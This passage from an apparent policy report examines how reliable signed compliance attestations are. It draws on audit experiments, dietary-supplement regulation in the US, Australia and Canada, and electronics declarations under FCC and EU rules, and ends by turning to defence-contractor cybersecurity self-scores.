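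Kleven and colleagues assigned the audits and the letters at random, but not the kinds of income people had. People who run small businesses may differ from salaried employees in other ways, including their attitude to tax, so the comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence than the effect of the audits and letters. Still, both results indicate that people who could hide income responded when they expected someone to check.

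This suggests that regulators should use attestations to collect facts that someone else can confirm. A regulator could ask how many units a company had shipped or which laboratory had tested them, and check the answers against the records of retailers and laboratories. If it asked only "Is your product safe?", it would have nothing to compare the answer with.

### Changing who pays the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this system. Auditors working under the usual arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the plants' true emissions were typically higher.

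A cluster of readings just below the limit, with a gap just above it, suggests that someone is adjusting the numbers. If auditors report what they measure, and plants don't aim precisely for the limit, about as many readings should fall slightly above it as slightly below. A regulator can look for this pattern in reports it already holds, before it sends anyone to a plant.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. Other staff rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The reform changed two parts of the deterrence condition by reducing an auditor's gain from a false report and raising the chance of getting caught.

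Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution. Under the old system, a plant could expect a reading just inside the limit whatever it emitted, so it had little to gain from cleaning up. Once readings followed actual emissions, a dirty plant risked action by the regulator.

This experiment is the most useful for comparing regimes because pollution in Gujarat fell as reporting became more honest. The earlier example of the coffee pot standard showed that more honest paperwork doesn't necessarily reduce harm. The result also suggests that a private checker can be more reliable than the company's own word, since the auditors did much better once someone other than the company chose them, paid them and re-checked their work.

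Plants in the treatment group received these changes as a package, so the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to save money by adopting only some of them. Re-checks alone might catch lenient auditors, or auditors who needed a client's fees might learn to accept the risk of being caught. Duflo and colleagues also observed the system for only two years, and companies may take longer than that to find ways of influencing auditors they didn't choose.

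### Large companies and their lawyers

Participants in the signature experiments knew whether their statements were true, because they had counted their own puzzles or seen the die. An executive who signs for a large company generally relies on reports from engineers and may sign a false statement in good faith. Requiring a signature might still help by prompting the executive to ask harder questions before signing. None of these experiments measured that effect, because the participants already had the facts they needed.

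A company also divides among several employees what each participant in the laboratory experiments did alone. One employee runs the tests, another decides which results to pass to management, and a third signs. The signer's oath may not influence the other two. A regulator could ask each of them to sign for their own part, but that too is untested.

Lawyers could strengthen or weaken these effects. They can qualify a statement until it is hard to call it false, which removes the clarity that made the French oath work best. But they also tell directors the possible consequences of a false statement and how likely the regulator is to discover it. A company with good legal advice may therefore respond to audits more predictably than an individual taxpayer does. It would not necessarily become more honest, since the same advice could show that a violation is worth the risk.

 

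The Danish result is harder to apply to companies, because no employer or bank independently reports how safe a product is. The company that makes the product holds most of the evidence. Where customers, suppliers or hospitals have records, a regulator can use them as a second source. Otherwise the company is like a taxpayer whose income nobody else reports, and the Danish audits found substantial tax evasion on such income.

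The Gujarat experiment is the closest match, since its subjects were businesses with money at stake. But an auditor can repeat a pollution reading fairly cheaply and compare it with a legal limit. Re-checking a long clinical trial is far more expensive, and for some new products experts don't agree on what to measure. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. If only a handful of people can assess a product and most have worked for its maker, choosing one at random does little to make the check independent.

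The Gujarat plants were also already running when they were audited. An auditor who could delay the launch of a valuable product would face much more pressure from the company, and the experiment did not test whether random assignment, central payment and re-checks would keep audits accurate under that pressure.

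## Dietary supplements: what checks of signed claims found

Companies that sell vitamins, herbal pills and similar products sign many attestations, on which their sales depend. Checks of these products can therefore show how reliable attestations are outside an experiment. In the United States, a company signs a statement that it holds evidence for its health claims, but officials have no power to see the evidence. In Australia, a company signs a similar statement, and the regulator can demand the evidence and cancel the product. In Canada, a company must submit evidence before sale, though it can largely vouch for its own factory.

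### A notice after sales begin

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, an American company can generally sell a supplement without first showing the FDA that it is safe or works. If the label makes a claim about how the product affects the body, such as "supports immunity", the company must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, notify the FDA within 30 days after it starts selling the product with that claim, and print a disclaimer that begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration."

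According to the FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling*, the notice gives the wording of the claim and includes a signed attestation that the company has evidence to support it. The evidence stays with the company. FDA staff usually take up to a month to review a notice, and they send a "courtesy letter" if they object, but the company doesn't have to reply. By the time the letter arrives, the product may have been on sale for two months.

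Staff often object because a claim amounts to a promise to treat a disease, which is allowed only for drugs. A manufacturer may claim that a supplement curbs appetite and helps with weight loss, for example, but not that it treats obesity. Claims that a nutrient reduces the risk of a disease, such as the claim that calcium reduces the risk of osteoporosis, fall under a third set of rules, and the FDA generally has to authorise them in advance. The same label can therefore include both claims that the FDA has reviewed and claims that it hasn't.

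FDA officials who doubt a supplement claim cannot force the company to show its evidence, according to *Dietary Supplements* (2012), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. They can ask, but companies sometimes decline. In court the FDA would have to prove that the claim was false or misleading, which is hard without seeing the company's evidence. A company with no evidence has broken the law, but officials have no sure way of finding out. A European inspector, by contrast, can demand a toymaker's technical file.

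### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's staff bought 127 supplements for weight loss or immune support, 67 from shops in five large cities and 60 online. They looked for a variety of brands and claims and did not seek out products that appeared to break the rules. They then asked the FDA for the companies' notices.

The FDA could find notices for only 21 of the 127 products, but this is better evidence of its poor filing than of companies failing to send notices. Staff couldn't search the scanned letters by product or company. The agency kept the paper copies in date order and had a backlog of almost a year's letters to scan. As a result, officials who suspected a product usually couldn't check what its maker had signed.

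Of the 21 notices, 17 lacked something that the rules required. Only 12 contained the statement that the company had evidence for its claims, which is the main purpose of the notice. Anyone at the FDA could have spotted a missing statement by reading the notice, without scientific expertise. Eleven notices listed claims that didn't match the product's label, although some of those companies may have sent other notices that the FDA couldn't find.

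Nine product labels lacked the disclaimer, and 26 (20 percent) carried claims about diseases, including influenza, herpes and HIV. One label included the promise of "a cure for every ailment".

The auditors next asked for the evidence. They left out eight products whose makers were abroad or unreachable, and requested evidence for the other 119. Companies were free to refuse. Of 104 manufacturers, 66 replied, sending 1,624 documents about 72 products. Of these documents, 557 were studies of people, and none of the 557 met all four of the FDA's recommendations for good evidence:

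| FDA recommendation | What the auditors found in the 557 human studies |
|---|---|
| The study should test the product, or something very similar | 2% tested the actual product |
| The company should weigh unfavourable evidence as well as favourable | 4% contradicted the company's claim |
| The study should be of high quality | 85% were not randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with parallel groups |
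| The study should address what the claim means | 34% were about disease, which supplements may not claim to treat |

The total of zero is not as bad as it sounds. Only about 11 of the studies tested the actual product, so nearly all were certain to miss the first recommendation. The second recommendation concerns the whole body of research, which no single study can represent. The recommendations are also voluntary, and a company could in principle have adequate evidence without following all of them.

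For 17 of the 72 products, the company sent no human study. For nine of those, it sent nothing that the FDA would count even as background information. One company submitted a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper, and others sent press releases, advertisements or links to Wikipedia. A more common weakness was that the study did not match the product. For example, to support a claim that green tea extract burns fat, one company sent a study of people drinking brewed green tea.

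The audit can't show what share of the signed statements were false. Nobody had a complete list of supplements on the market, so the auditors couldn't draw a random sample. They also didn't judge whether each company's evidence was good enough, which would have required a full scientific review. Companies with weak evidence had a reason not to reply, so the 72 files may well have been better than average. The auditors had no way to check this.

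The Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek the power to demand evidence. Congress could instead require approval for every claim, but the auditors warned that the FDA might not be able to afford the work without dedicated funding. The FDA said it would consider the recommendation, but the web page for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* lists it as closed in May 2017 without being implemented. The FDA now accepts the notices through an online portal and posts them publicly, so outsiders can compare a notice with a label, but they still can't see the evidence.

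### Testing the contents

A laboratory can answer a simpler question, which is whether a supplement contains what its label lists. Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023), in *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*, bought sports supplements online that advertised one of five plant-based ingredients. They discarded six whose actual labels didn't list any of the five, and tested the remaining 57. They concluded that 89 percent of the labels were inaccurate. Their product-by-product results break down like this:

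| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Listed ingredient not detected | 23 |
| Ingredient present, but the amount was more than 10% off | 21 |
| Ingredient present, but the label gave no amount | 7 |
| Amount within 10% of the label | 6 |

The 89 percent includes the seven products whose labels gave no amount to compare. Of the other 50 products, 44 failed, or 88 percent. One product contained more than three times the amount on its label, and another contained only 0.02 percent of the labeled amount.

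Seven products contained at least one ingredient that the FDA prohibits in supplements, mostly synthetic stimulants. Five of the seven named a prohibited ingredient on the label, so an official could have found them without laboratory tests.

These results cannot be applied to the whole market, because the researchers chose products with ingredients they had reason to worry about, and the results varied widely by ingredient. None of the 13 products that listed the plant *Rauwolfia vomitoria* contained a detectable amount of it, while all 21 that listed methylliberine, a relative of caffeine, did contain it. If the researchers had bought 21 *Rauwolfia* products and 13 methylliberine products and seen the same pattern, the share of all tested products missing their listed ingredient would have risen from 40 percent to 54 percent, even though the market was the same.

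Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier tests with better results. In one, the amount of ephedra, a plant stimulant that the FDA has since banned, was within 10 percent of the label in 6 of 12 products. In the other, 9 of 20 products met the same standard for caffeine. All three tests found many inaccurate labels, but they provide very little evidence about how often ordinary supplements such as vitamin C are mislabelled.

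### Australia's random reviews

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), keeps the kind of list that American auditors lacked, a register of about 12,000 "listed medicines", mostly vitamins, minerals and herbal products. The company responsible for a product, called its sponsor, may use only ingredients that the TGA has already permitted. The sponsor certifies that the product meets the rules and that it holds evidence for the product's claims, and can then sell it without any evaluation by the TGA. The TGA can later demand the evidence, and may cancel the product's listing if the sponsor doesn't supply it within 20 working days.

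The TGA has selected some products for review at random by computer and others because it suspected a problem. In the year to June 2016, about two-thirds of completed reviews were random. The TGA's *Annual Performance Statistics Report July 2016 to June 2017* (2017) combines the results for both kinds of review. Of 408 medicines whose compliance the agency could determine, 81, or 20 percent, had no breaches. The TGA sent the sponsors of the other 327 a warning or a notice proposing to cancel the product. Sponsors fixed the problems with 207 products, which stayed on the register, and withdrew another 76. The TGA cancelled the remaining 44.

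Later reports give separate rates for random reviews. The rates below for the years ending June 2018 and June 2019 come from the TGA's *Annual Performance Statistics Report July 2018 to June 2019*.

| Year to June | Random reviews started | Share with breaches, all reviews | Share with breaches, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 340 | 80% | – |
| 2017 | 87 | 79% | – |
| 2018 | 143 | 75% | 88% |
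| 2019 | 12 | 73% | 89% |

The last random figure is based on about 71 medicines, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 81 to 96 percent. The percentages also leave out 198 medicines that sponsors withdrew over the four years when the TGA first asked for information. Some sponsors may have had innocent reasons, but one with good evidence would usually have sent it, so the true rate of breaches was probably a little higher.

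In the year to June 2019, targeted reviews found breaches 57 percent of the time, less often than random reviews did. The TGA had targeted many products to see whether they carried a particular warning, and most of them did. A targeted failure rate depends on what the regulator decides to look for, so it can understate the overall breach rate as well as overstate it. For the same reason, the combined rates for targeted and random reviews are a poor guide to trends. In 2017 the TGA took near-identical combined rates of 80 and 79 percent as a sign that doing more reviews had not improved compliance. But the two years weren't comparable, because random reviews had fallen from about two-thirds of the total to about a quarter.

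Some breaches are labelling faults or misleading advertisements rather than false statements about evidence. The TGA's *Annual Performance Statistics Report July 2017 to June 2018* (2018) reports that 66 percent of the randomly chosen medicines with breaches lacked sufficient evidence for their claims. Since 88 percent of the random sample had breaches, sponsors had falsely certified their evidence for about 58 percent of it. The equivalent figure for the following year is about 39 percent, but the TGA didn't examine the evidence in every review. When it did examine the evidence for a medicine with breaches, the evidence was insufficient 92 percent of the time.

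These two figures are the closest thing in the supplement data to a rate of false attestation, though each could be off by 12 or 13 percentage points. They don't show how many sponsors lied, because a sponsor may have believed that a study of a different dose supported its product, as with the American company and its green tea. The TGA also doesn't say whether its "mathematical model" gave every medicine the same chance of selection. Still, Becker's theory predicts a rate of this size when a false statement is profitable and officials seldom check.

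### What happens to sponsors without evidence

The TGA started 12 random reviews in the year to June 2019, down from 340 three years earlier. TGA (2019) attributes a drop in completed reviews to long targeted projects, including one on 94 sunscreens. John McEwen, a doctor who studied the period that followed, could find no published report of a random review since late 2018, according to a press release from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, *New study suggests only 2% of Listed Medicines added to the TGA* (2026). The TGA's guidance still describes random reviews as part of its programme.

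McEwen looked at 2022 and 2023, when sponsors listed about 3,000 new products. The TGA published 215 targeted reviews. Of these, 62 dealt with whether a product worked, equal to about 2 percent of the number of new listings. Only six of the 62 included a full evaluation of the sponsor's evidence.

Sponsors therefore risk little by not holding evidence. The TGA's *Efficacy of listed medicines for exercise performance* links to a case in which the agency issued one company infringement notices for $82,500 over an alleged failure to hold information. If every sponsor without evidence had a 2 percent chance of paying that much, the expected penalty would be $1,650. Most health claims on a national brand are worth more than that. A sponsor might lose more if the TGA cancelled its product, but most sponsors caught in the random and targeted reviews corrected the problem and kept selling.

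The TGA does a lot of other checking. TGA (2026) reports 896 compliance actions on listed medicines in the year to June 2025, ranging from educational letters to fines. Sponsors fixed 72 percent of the medicines that received a low- or medium-level action. Staff also scan new listings every week to raise problems before sponsors are likely to start selling. This work probably removes many bad claims, but without random reviews nobody can tell whether the share of listed medicines with breaches is now below 88 or 89 percent.

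When the TGA uses its power to demand evidence, it can act quickly on unsupported claims. In a review published in May 2026, it asked for the evidence behind 21 magnesium products that promised to improve exercise performance. Sponsors of all 21 replied, whereas the American auditors, who could only ask, got evidence for 61 percent of the products they inquired about. TGA staff could also judge the evidence, and they found it good enough for only five products. Of the other 16, ten left the market and six dropped the claim. The TGA chose these products deliberately, so the 76 percent failure rate can't be generalized to other supplements.

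### Canada's approved products

In Canada, every natural health product needs a licence before sale. The category includes vitamins, herbal and homeopathic remedies, and some toothpastes. Health Canada reviews the company's evidence that the product is safe and effective. The factory needs a separate site licence, for which Health Canada relies largely on the manufacturer's written declaration that it follows good manufacturing practices, such as testing for contamination. *Natural Health Products* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2021) covers both kinds of licence.

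The auditors concluded that Health Canada had licensed products on appropriate evidence. But when they examined 75 licensed products for sale on Canadian websites, they found misleading advertising for 88 percent of them and misleading labels on 56 percent. Some labels carried claims that the department had never authorised, such as burning fat. Others gave the wrong dose, or recommended a product for children as young as three when the licence covered only adolescents and adults.

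The audit report doesn't explain how the auditors chose the 75 products. They may have looked for suspicious ones or taken the first ones they found. The percentages therefore show that misleading labels were easy to find among approved products, but not how common such labels were across the market.

The Canadian results also do not show that approval made labels worse than in the United States, where 20 percent of the Inspector General's sample had prohibited disease claims. The Canadian auditors counted many more kinds of fault, including warnings in print too small to read. They could do so because each product's licence set out what the label should contain, while American auditors had no approved wording to compare with the label. Approval therefore makes later checks easier, though this helps only if the checks are carried out.

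Health Canada rarely checked labels and advertisements unless someone complained. Companies didn't have to tell it when a product went on sale, so it didn't know which of its 91,000 licences belonged to products on the market. The maximum fine was $5,000, compared with $5 million for over-the-counter drugs. A company that earned more than $5,000 from an exaggerated label would still profit after paying the fine, unless the department also suspended its licence.

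The site licences resemble American attestations more closely. Auditors reviewed 25 of them and found that for 12 sites, Health Canada had not verified one or more key items, such as product test results. For the other 13, it had relied on inspections done by other regulators or for other purposes, but for 10 of these it had no evidence that the inspectors had looked at the natural health products. By contrast, Health Canada inspects a drug factory before its products go on sale.

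Health Canada inspected 46 sites between 2017 and 2019, found quality problems at every one, and took regulatory action against nearly half. It had picked some sites at random and others because they had a poor record or made sterile products, so this sample isn't representative either. But even a sample weighted towards bad sites would normally include a few good ones. The department separately reviewed test results from 35 companies and found problems at all of them, including expired raw materials and excessive contamination.

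A product licence can do little about a bad factory or a dishonest importer, because reviewers who approve a recipe can't tell what a company will later put in the product. In one case in 2017, a person was hospitalised after taking one or more of three licensed products from the same importer. Tests showed that one of the products contained drugs that could cause miscarriages and birth defects. Health Canada seized the stock, asked for a recall and eventually cancelled the licence, but the company was still offering the product on its Canadian website in October 2020.

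### Low risk, wide access and private seals

The usual defence of light rules for supplements is that the products are unlikely to hurt anyone. Australia's random and targeted reviews give this some support. Although breaches were common, the TGA identified no safety breaches in the year to June 2018 and one in the following year. It had, however, recorded 22 in the year to June 2017. Many sponsors had falsely certified their evidence, but this usually meant that a product might not work rather than that it was dangerous.

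Australia's low number may be due more to its list of permitted ingredients than to the nature of supplements. Sponsors attest to their claims, but the TGA has already checked the ingredients, though it can make mistakes. According to Pharmacy Daily's *TGA takes next steps on Andrographis*, the agency has proposed removing a herb used in cold and flu remedies from the list after some people had severe allergic reactions. American companies face no equivalent list, and three of the sports supplements that Cohen and colleagues tested contained a stimulant that no country has ever approved as a drug. The disease claims in the American sample also matter because people can be harmed if they take a product that doesn't work in place of effective treatment.

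Canada's experience weakens another argument, that a prior check would keep useful or traditional products from people who want them. Health Canada issued more than 91,000 product licences between 2004 and the audit, and estimated that only about half of the products reached the market. But it charged no application fee and accepted evidence from traditional use and homeopathic practice. A regulator that insisted on clinical trials would refuse far more products, and many small companies couldn't afford to apply. Australia takes a middle course, in which the government approves ingredients and companies certify claims. This keeps most of the access while guarding against the worst harms.

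Companies can also pay a private certifier to test a supplement and let them print the certifier's seal on the label. This could help with the errors that Cohen and colleagues found, because a laboratory can measure how much of an ingredient a capsule contains. However, a seal for accurate contents does not show whether the ingredient works. The seals' effect is also hard to judge. Careful companies are more likely to apply for one, so their products might be better than average even without the testing, and Cohen and colleagues did not report separate results for products with seals. The certifier also depends on fees from the companies it checks, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the reform.

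### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

American companies have even more freedom with some food ingredients. A company can conclude for itself that an ingredient is in the legal category "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and put it in food without telling the FDA. Officials then have no signed statement to check and may not know that people are eating the ingredient.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed that companies notify it when they conclude that an ingredient is safe. They would not need its approval, so each company would still decide whether its own ingredient was safe. With a register of these notices, officials could see which ingredients companies had cleared and look into the ones that worried them. How much safety this added would depend on whether officials could search the notices, whether they could demand the evidence behind them, and whether they had the staff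 to read it. The 1994 supplement rules got these details wrong.

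## Radio and electronic equipment: what checks of declared products found

Regulators can check a manufacturer's claims about electronics much more easily than claims about supplements. A laboratory with a measuring receiver can measure whether a computer's radio noise exceeds the legal limit, whereas finding out whether a herbal extract burns fat takes a trial on people. European authorities have repeatedly bought electronic products and tested them to check such claims.

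### The two American routes

Nearly every electronic device emits some radio energy. Phones and Wi-Fi routers do so on purpose, while computers and LED lamps emit it as a by-product of their circuits, and this stray energy can disturb nearby equipment. According to the FCC (2013), most transmitters need approval before sale, but devices that don't transmit can typically be sold on the supplier's own assurance that they comply.

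The eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, the online text of the federal rules, gives the steps for each route. Under a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the responsible company measures the device's emissions, or follows another procedure that the FCC accepts, and concludes that the device complies. The company may be the manufacturer, assembler or importer, but it must be in the United States. It doesn't send the FCC a sample or data unless the agency asks.

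In the approval route, which the FCC calls certification, a private body recognised by the agency usually reviews the application. The applicant must submit test data from an accredited laboratory that the FCC also recognises (FCC, 2023). The certifier grants the application if the device is capable of meeting the technical standards, and the company can't start selling the device until then. A laptop with Wi-Fi has to satisfy the rules for both routes because it contains a transmitter as well as ordinary circuits.

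Even certification depends on signed statements. The applicant signs a statement that everything in the application is true to the best of its knowledge, and the person who ran or supervised the tests signs one vouching for the data.

According to the FCC's *Report and Order*, the agency assigns devices to an authorization route by how likely they are to cause harmful interference and how serious the effects would be. Transmitters rank higher on both counts because they are designed to emit radio energy. Some must also meet limits on human exposure to that energy, and a violation could harm people's health.

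### Why computers moved from approval to declaration

Electronic Design's *Getting to Know the New FCC Procedure for Digital Devices* (1996) reports that all personal computers and their accessories needed certification too until August 1996. Manufacturers sent the FCC's laboratory a written application, a test report, a fee and sometimes the device itself. The amateur radio association ARRL reported that the process could take 35 days or more. For a computer model that sells for only a year, 35 days is about a tenth of its time on the market.

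The FCC predicted in *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996) that declarations would save industry about $250 million a year in administrative expenses and protect radio services just as well. The savings estimate is somewhat doubtful. ARRL attributes the same figure to the computer industry, and describes it as the gain from eliminating the wait rather than the paperwork. The FCC also said it didn't have to prepare a cost-benefit analysis, according to *Amendments of Parts 2 and 15 of the Federal Communication Commission Rules* (1996), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

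The FCC required an accredited laboratory to test each declared product, and the company had to keep a file with the measurements, the test date, the tester's name and photographs of the test set-up. If the FCC asked for the data, the company had 14 days to produce it. This put an official who doubted a computer maker's declaration in a much stronger position than one who doubted a supplement maker's notice.

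Accreditation also affected trade. Under the 1996 rule, a foreign laboratory could qualify only if its country had an agreement with the United States that opened similar work to American laboratories. A manufacturer in any other country had to send its products abroad for testing, even if there was a competent laboratory nearby. If a regulator accepts a declaration based on tests from any competent laboratory, an exporter can avoid paying for a second test of the same product. The saving is probably largest when two countries set the same limits but each would otherwise require tests by its own laboratories. The FCC gave alignment with other countries' procedures as one reason for the 1996 change.

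In 2017 the FCC stopped requiring accredited testing for declared devices. It merged two kinds of self-approval, only one of which had required accredited testing and a logo. The FCC (2017) reasoned that accredited laboratories were no longer necessary because testing technology, equipment and standards had advanced. A few commenters objected to relaxing the testing rules, but the agency did not expect the change to raise the risk of interference appreciably. It kept the option of moving a type of device back to certification if that type caused problems. The merger slightly tightened the rules for products that had never needed accredited testing, because their suppliers now had to include a compliance statement and name a responsible party in the United States.

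The agency also found that devices in the accredited group had a high level of compliance, according to *FCC Reforms Its Equipment Approval Processes* (2017), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But accredited laboratories were testing those devices at the time, so the devices' record can't show how well suppliers would comply once they could use any laboratory.

### No American compliance rate

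No one appears to have published the share of declared devices in American shops that meet the emission limits. The FCC would have trouble estimating it, because suppliers don't register declared devices and the agency has no list from which to draw a random sample.

The only test result found for this report is decades old. The Los Angeles Times' *Some 75% of personal computers recently tested* (1988), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that about 75 percent of the personal computers the FCC had recently tested failed its interference standards. The article didn't give the number of computers tested or explain how the FCC chose them, so the figure may cover only computers the FCC already suspected of failing.

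When computers still needed approval, some companies allegedly modified the machine they submitted so that it would pass, then sold machines without the modification. As with Canada's licensed supplements, approval did not ensure that companies sold what had been approved.

The FCC requires its private certifiers to do some of this checking by sampling about 5 percent of the devices they have certified. The agency decided to revise the sampling procedures in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), and it also ordered its staff to start publishing significant failures. A list of failures alone will not give a compliance rate, and the sampling covers certified devices, which certifiers have already reviewed, rather than declared ones.

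### What European authorities found when they tested

The European Union accepts manufacturers' declarations of compliance for many electronic products, and national authorities sometimes run joint campaigns to test those products. The most useful source on these campaigns is the EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020). EMC ADCO is the group of authorities that enforce the rules on electromagnetic compatibility, which require that a device not disturb other equipment or be too easily disturbed itself.

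Authorities in eleven countries collected 97 LED lamps and similar lighting products between July 2019 and March 2020, aiming for a "quasi-random" selection across prices and countries of origin. They checked each product's markings and declaration, then measured its emissions. An earlier campaign had covered the same kind of product in 2011.

| Campaign | Products | Paperwork passed | Emissions passed | Both passed |
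|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 168 | 29% | 62% | 17% |
| 2019–20 | 97 | 55% | 75% | 40% |

Three-quarters of the products in the later campaign stayed within the emission limits, and many of the faults in the rest were matters such as a missing address. Press coverage of such campaigns tends to report the figures in the last column, which make the market look worse than it is. Both pass rates rose over the nine years, but fewer countries took part in the later campaign, so some of the increase may come from where the authorities bought the products.

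The paperwork turned out to be a poor guide to the emissions. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the share of products passing both in 2019–20 would be 55 percent of 75 percent, or 41 percent. The actual share was 40 percent. The same calculation for 2011 gives 18 percent, against an actual 17. EMC ADCO also broke down the later emissions results by the state of the declaration:

| Declaration | Products | Within emission limits |
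|---|---|---|
| Supplied and correct | 62 | 48 (77%) |
| Supplied with errors | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Not supplied | 22 | 14 (64%) |

Products with faulty declarations did slightly better than those with correct ones, though 13 products are too few to draw a conclusion from. Products without a declaration did worst, but the gap between them and the products with correct declarations could also be due to chance.

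Of the 75 products with a declaration, 16 exceeded the limits, which their makers could have discovered through laboratory testing. That is a false attestation rate of 21 percent, or between 12 and 31 percent if we treat the sample as random. This rate may slightly overstate serious violations, because the authorities counted any reading above the limit as a failure and made no allowance for measurement error.

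The paperwork also helps inspectors find someone responsible for a product, a benefit these figures don't measure, though 26 of the 97 products lacked the manufacturer's address.

A more recent campaign, on LED tubes that replace fluorescent ones, found much higher failure rates. Laboratories tested the tubes between August and November 2025, and 33 of 55 failed on electromagnetic compatibility, according to *Tubes de remplacement LED*, a report from JACOP, an EU programme of joint product checks. Authorities found faults in the warnings, markings or instructions of 31 out of 58. These results don't show that compliance has fallen sharply since 2020, because the samples and tests were different. The authorities had already singled out this product group for investigation, and each preselected samples to suit its own market. The tests also used a newer standard that covers a wider range of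 frequencies, and they measured resistance to disturbance as well as emissions.

New types of product may comply even less often. When European authorities examined LED floodlights, then a fairly recent replacement for halogen ones, only 5 of 82 met both the electromagnetic and the electrical safety requirements, according to *Majority LED Floodlights non-compliant*, a summary by the compliance vendor ProductIP.

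### Why regulators put up with these failures

A drug regulator that found a fifth of its companies' statements false would face an inquiry. Authorities for radio and electronic equipment instead recommend more publicity and testing while continuing to accept declarations, and they have decent reasons for doing so.

As with the pollution readings in Gujarat, a fairly cheap measurement can settle a dispute, although EMC ADCO complains that its campaigns take significant resources. Most of the harm is also local and reversible. For example, a lamp that emits radio interference may spoil reception in the same house until someone switches it off.

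Suppose that a quarter of models break the limits, that a check before sale would catch 80 percent of those, and that review and delay would cost $20,000 per model. Approval would then be worth its cost only if the average bad model did more than $100,000 of harm before someone took it off the market. Counting good products wrongly refused would raise this threshold. Few lamps are likely to do that much harm, but a transmitter that blocked an emergency channel could, which is a reason to keep requiring approval before sale for transmitters.

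Regulators can also withdraw a bad product, though this removes it more effectively from shops than from homes. In the LED tube campaign, 50 of the 58 samples failed at least one requirement. By February 2026, authorities had withdrawn nine products from the market and stopped sales of three, but had recalled only one from people who had already bought it. Of the 27 failing samples whose risk they had assessed, they rated 16 low, nine medium, one high and one serious. The local-harm argument is weaker for these tubes than for radio noise alone, because five samples did not adequately protect users from touching live parts.

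### When the supplier is the danger

Since 2022 the FCC has tightened its rules to protect national security, a concern that has little to do with interference. It keeps a "Covered List" of suppliers and products that other parts of the government have judged an unacceptable risk. Covered equipment can't be authorised by either declaration or certification. Suppliers named on the list, such as Huawei, must apply for certification even for their other products.

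The FCC then barred any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs from testing products for certification or declarations (FCC, 2025). Prohibited entities include companies on several government security and sanctions lists, and a stake of 10 percent or more counts as ownership. By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or been denied it (FCC, 2026). Most laboratories in China were still operating, and the FCC estimates that they test about 75 percent of all electronics, according to the Reuters report *FCC to vote on proposal to ban Chinese labs* (Shepardson, 2026). The FCC has proposed phasing out, over two years, every laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement. For certified products, this would restore a stricter form of the trade barrier that came with accreditation in 1996.

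In July 2026 the FCC wrote in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that the assumptions behind declarations "no longer hold", because it can no longer presume that suppliers follow the measurement procedures or use competent laboratories. It proposed that suppliers register every declared device and that the FCC publish the list. According to Mondaq's *FCC to Strengthen Equipment Authorization Process to Protect US National Security*, the agency had earlier asked whether declared products should be tested in accredited laboratories again. Requiring this would undo the main change of 2017.

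A register would give the FCC the list it lacks for random audits, but it would do much less about a hostile supplier. A router's maker could truthfully declare that it meets every emission limit, even if the router copies its owner's traffic to a foreign intelligence service. If the FCC added a line about hidden functions to the form, a supplier working for a foreign government would sign that too, and might not care about a fine.

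The FCC may also struggle to collect a penalty. In 2024 it proposed fining Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, about $730,000, the legal maximum, for false statements about its US agent, the person who is supposed to accept legal papers for the company. Eken made these statements under the certification route, where prior review did not stop them.

Certification misses the same things as a declaration, because the laboratory measures the same emissions. The device may also change after the laboratory tests it. Manufacturers update router software over the internet, and an update could add a function that no laboratory has tested. The FCC can't simply forbid updates, because owners need them to fix security flaws. When its own rules could have cut off patches for foreign-made drones and routers already authorised for use, it waived those rules until 2029.

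The agency has therefore started to regulate products by who made them and where. It added foreign-made drones to the Covered List in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. Foreign-made mobile robots and networked power inverters followed in July, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). From October 2026 it also refuses any device containing certain components from a listed supplier if it would have refused the same device made by that supplier.

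These rules don't depend on a suspect company's honesty, but they also cover many harmless products. A company with a new foreign-made router can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval". The application covers the company's corporate structure and its plans for moving production to the United States, so for home routers the government has moved from checking the device to vetting the company. Netgear and Amazon have obtained such approvals for some of their routers.

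## Cybersecurity and data protection: self-reported scores against measured ones

American defence contractors attest to their own conduct, such as how they control passwords, encrypt files and respond to break-ins, whereas a lamp's maker attests to a finished product that a laboratory can buy and measure. Outsiders can rarely check a statement about conduct without the company's cooperation, and it can stop being true the day after the company signs it. Many safety commitments by frontier AI developers are also about conduct, including promises to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

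### How contractors score themselves

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must be protected under law or government policy. Since 2016 these companies have had to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). For the first few years a contractor could mostly vouch for itself by writing a security plan.

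The department then introduced a score, which ranges from −203 for a company that meets none of the 110 requirements to 110 for one that meets them all. Each requirement is worth just under three points on average, so a company with a score of 80 has typically failed to meet ten or eleven.

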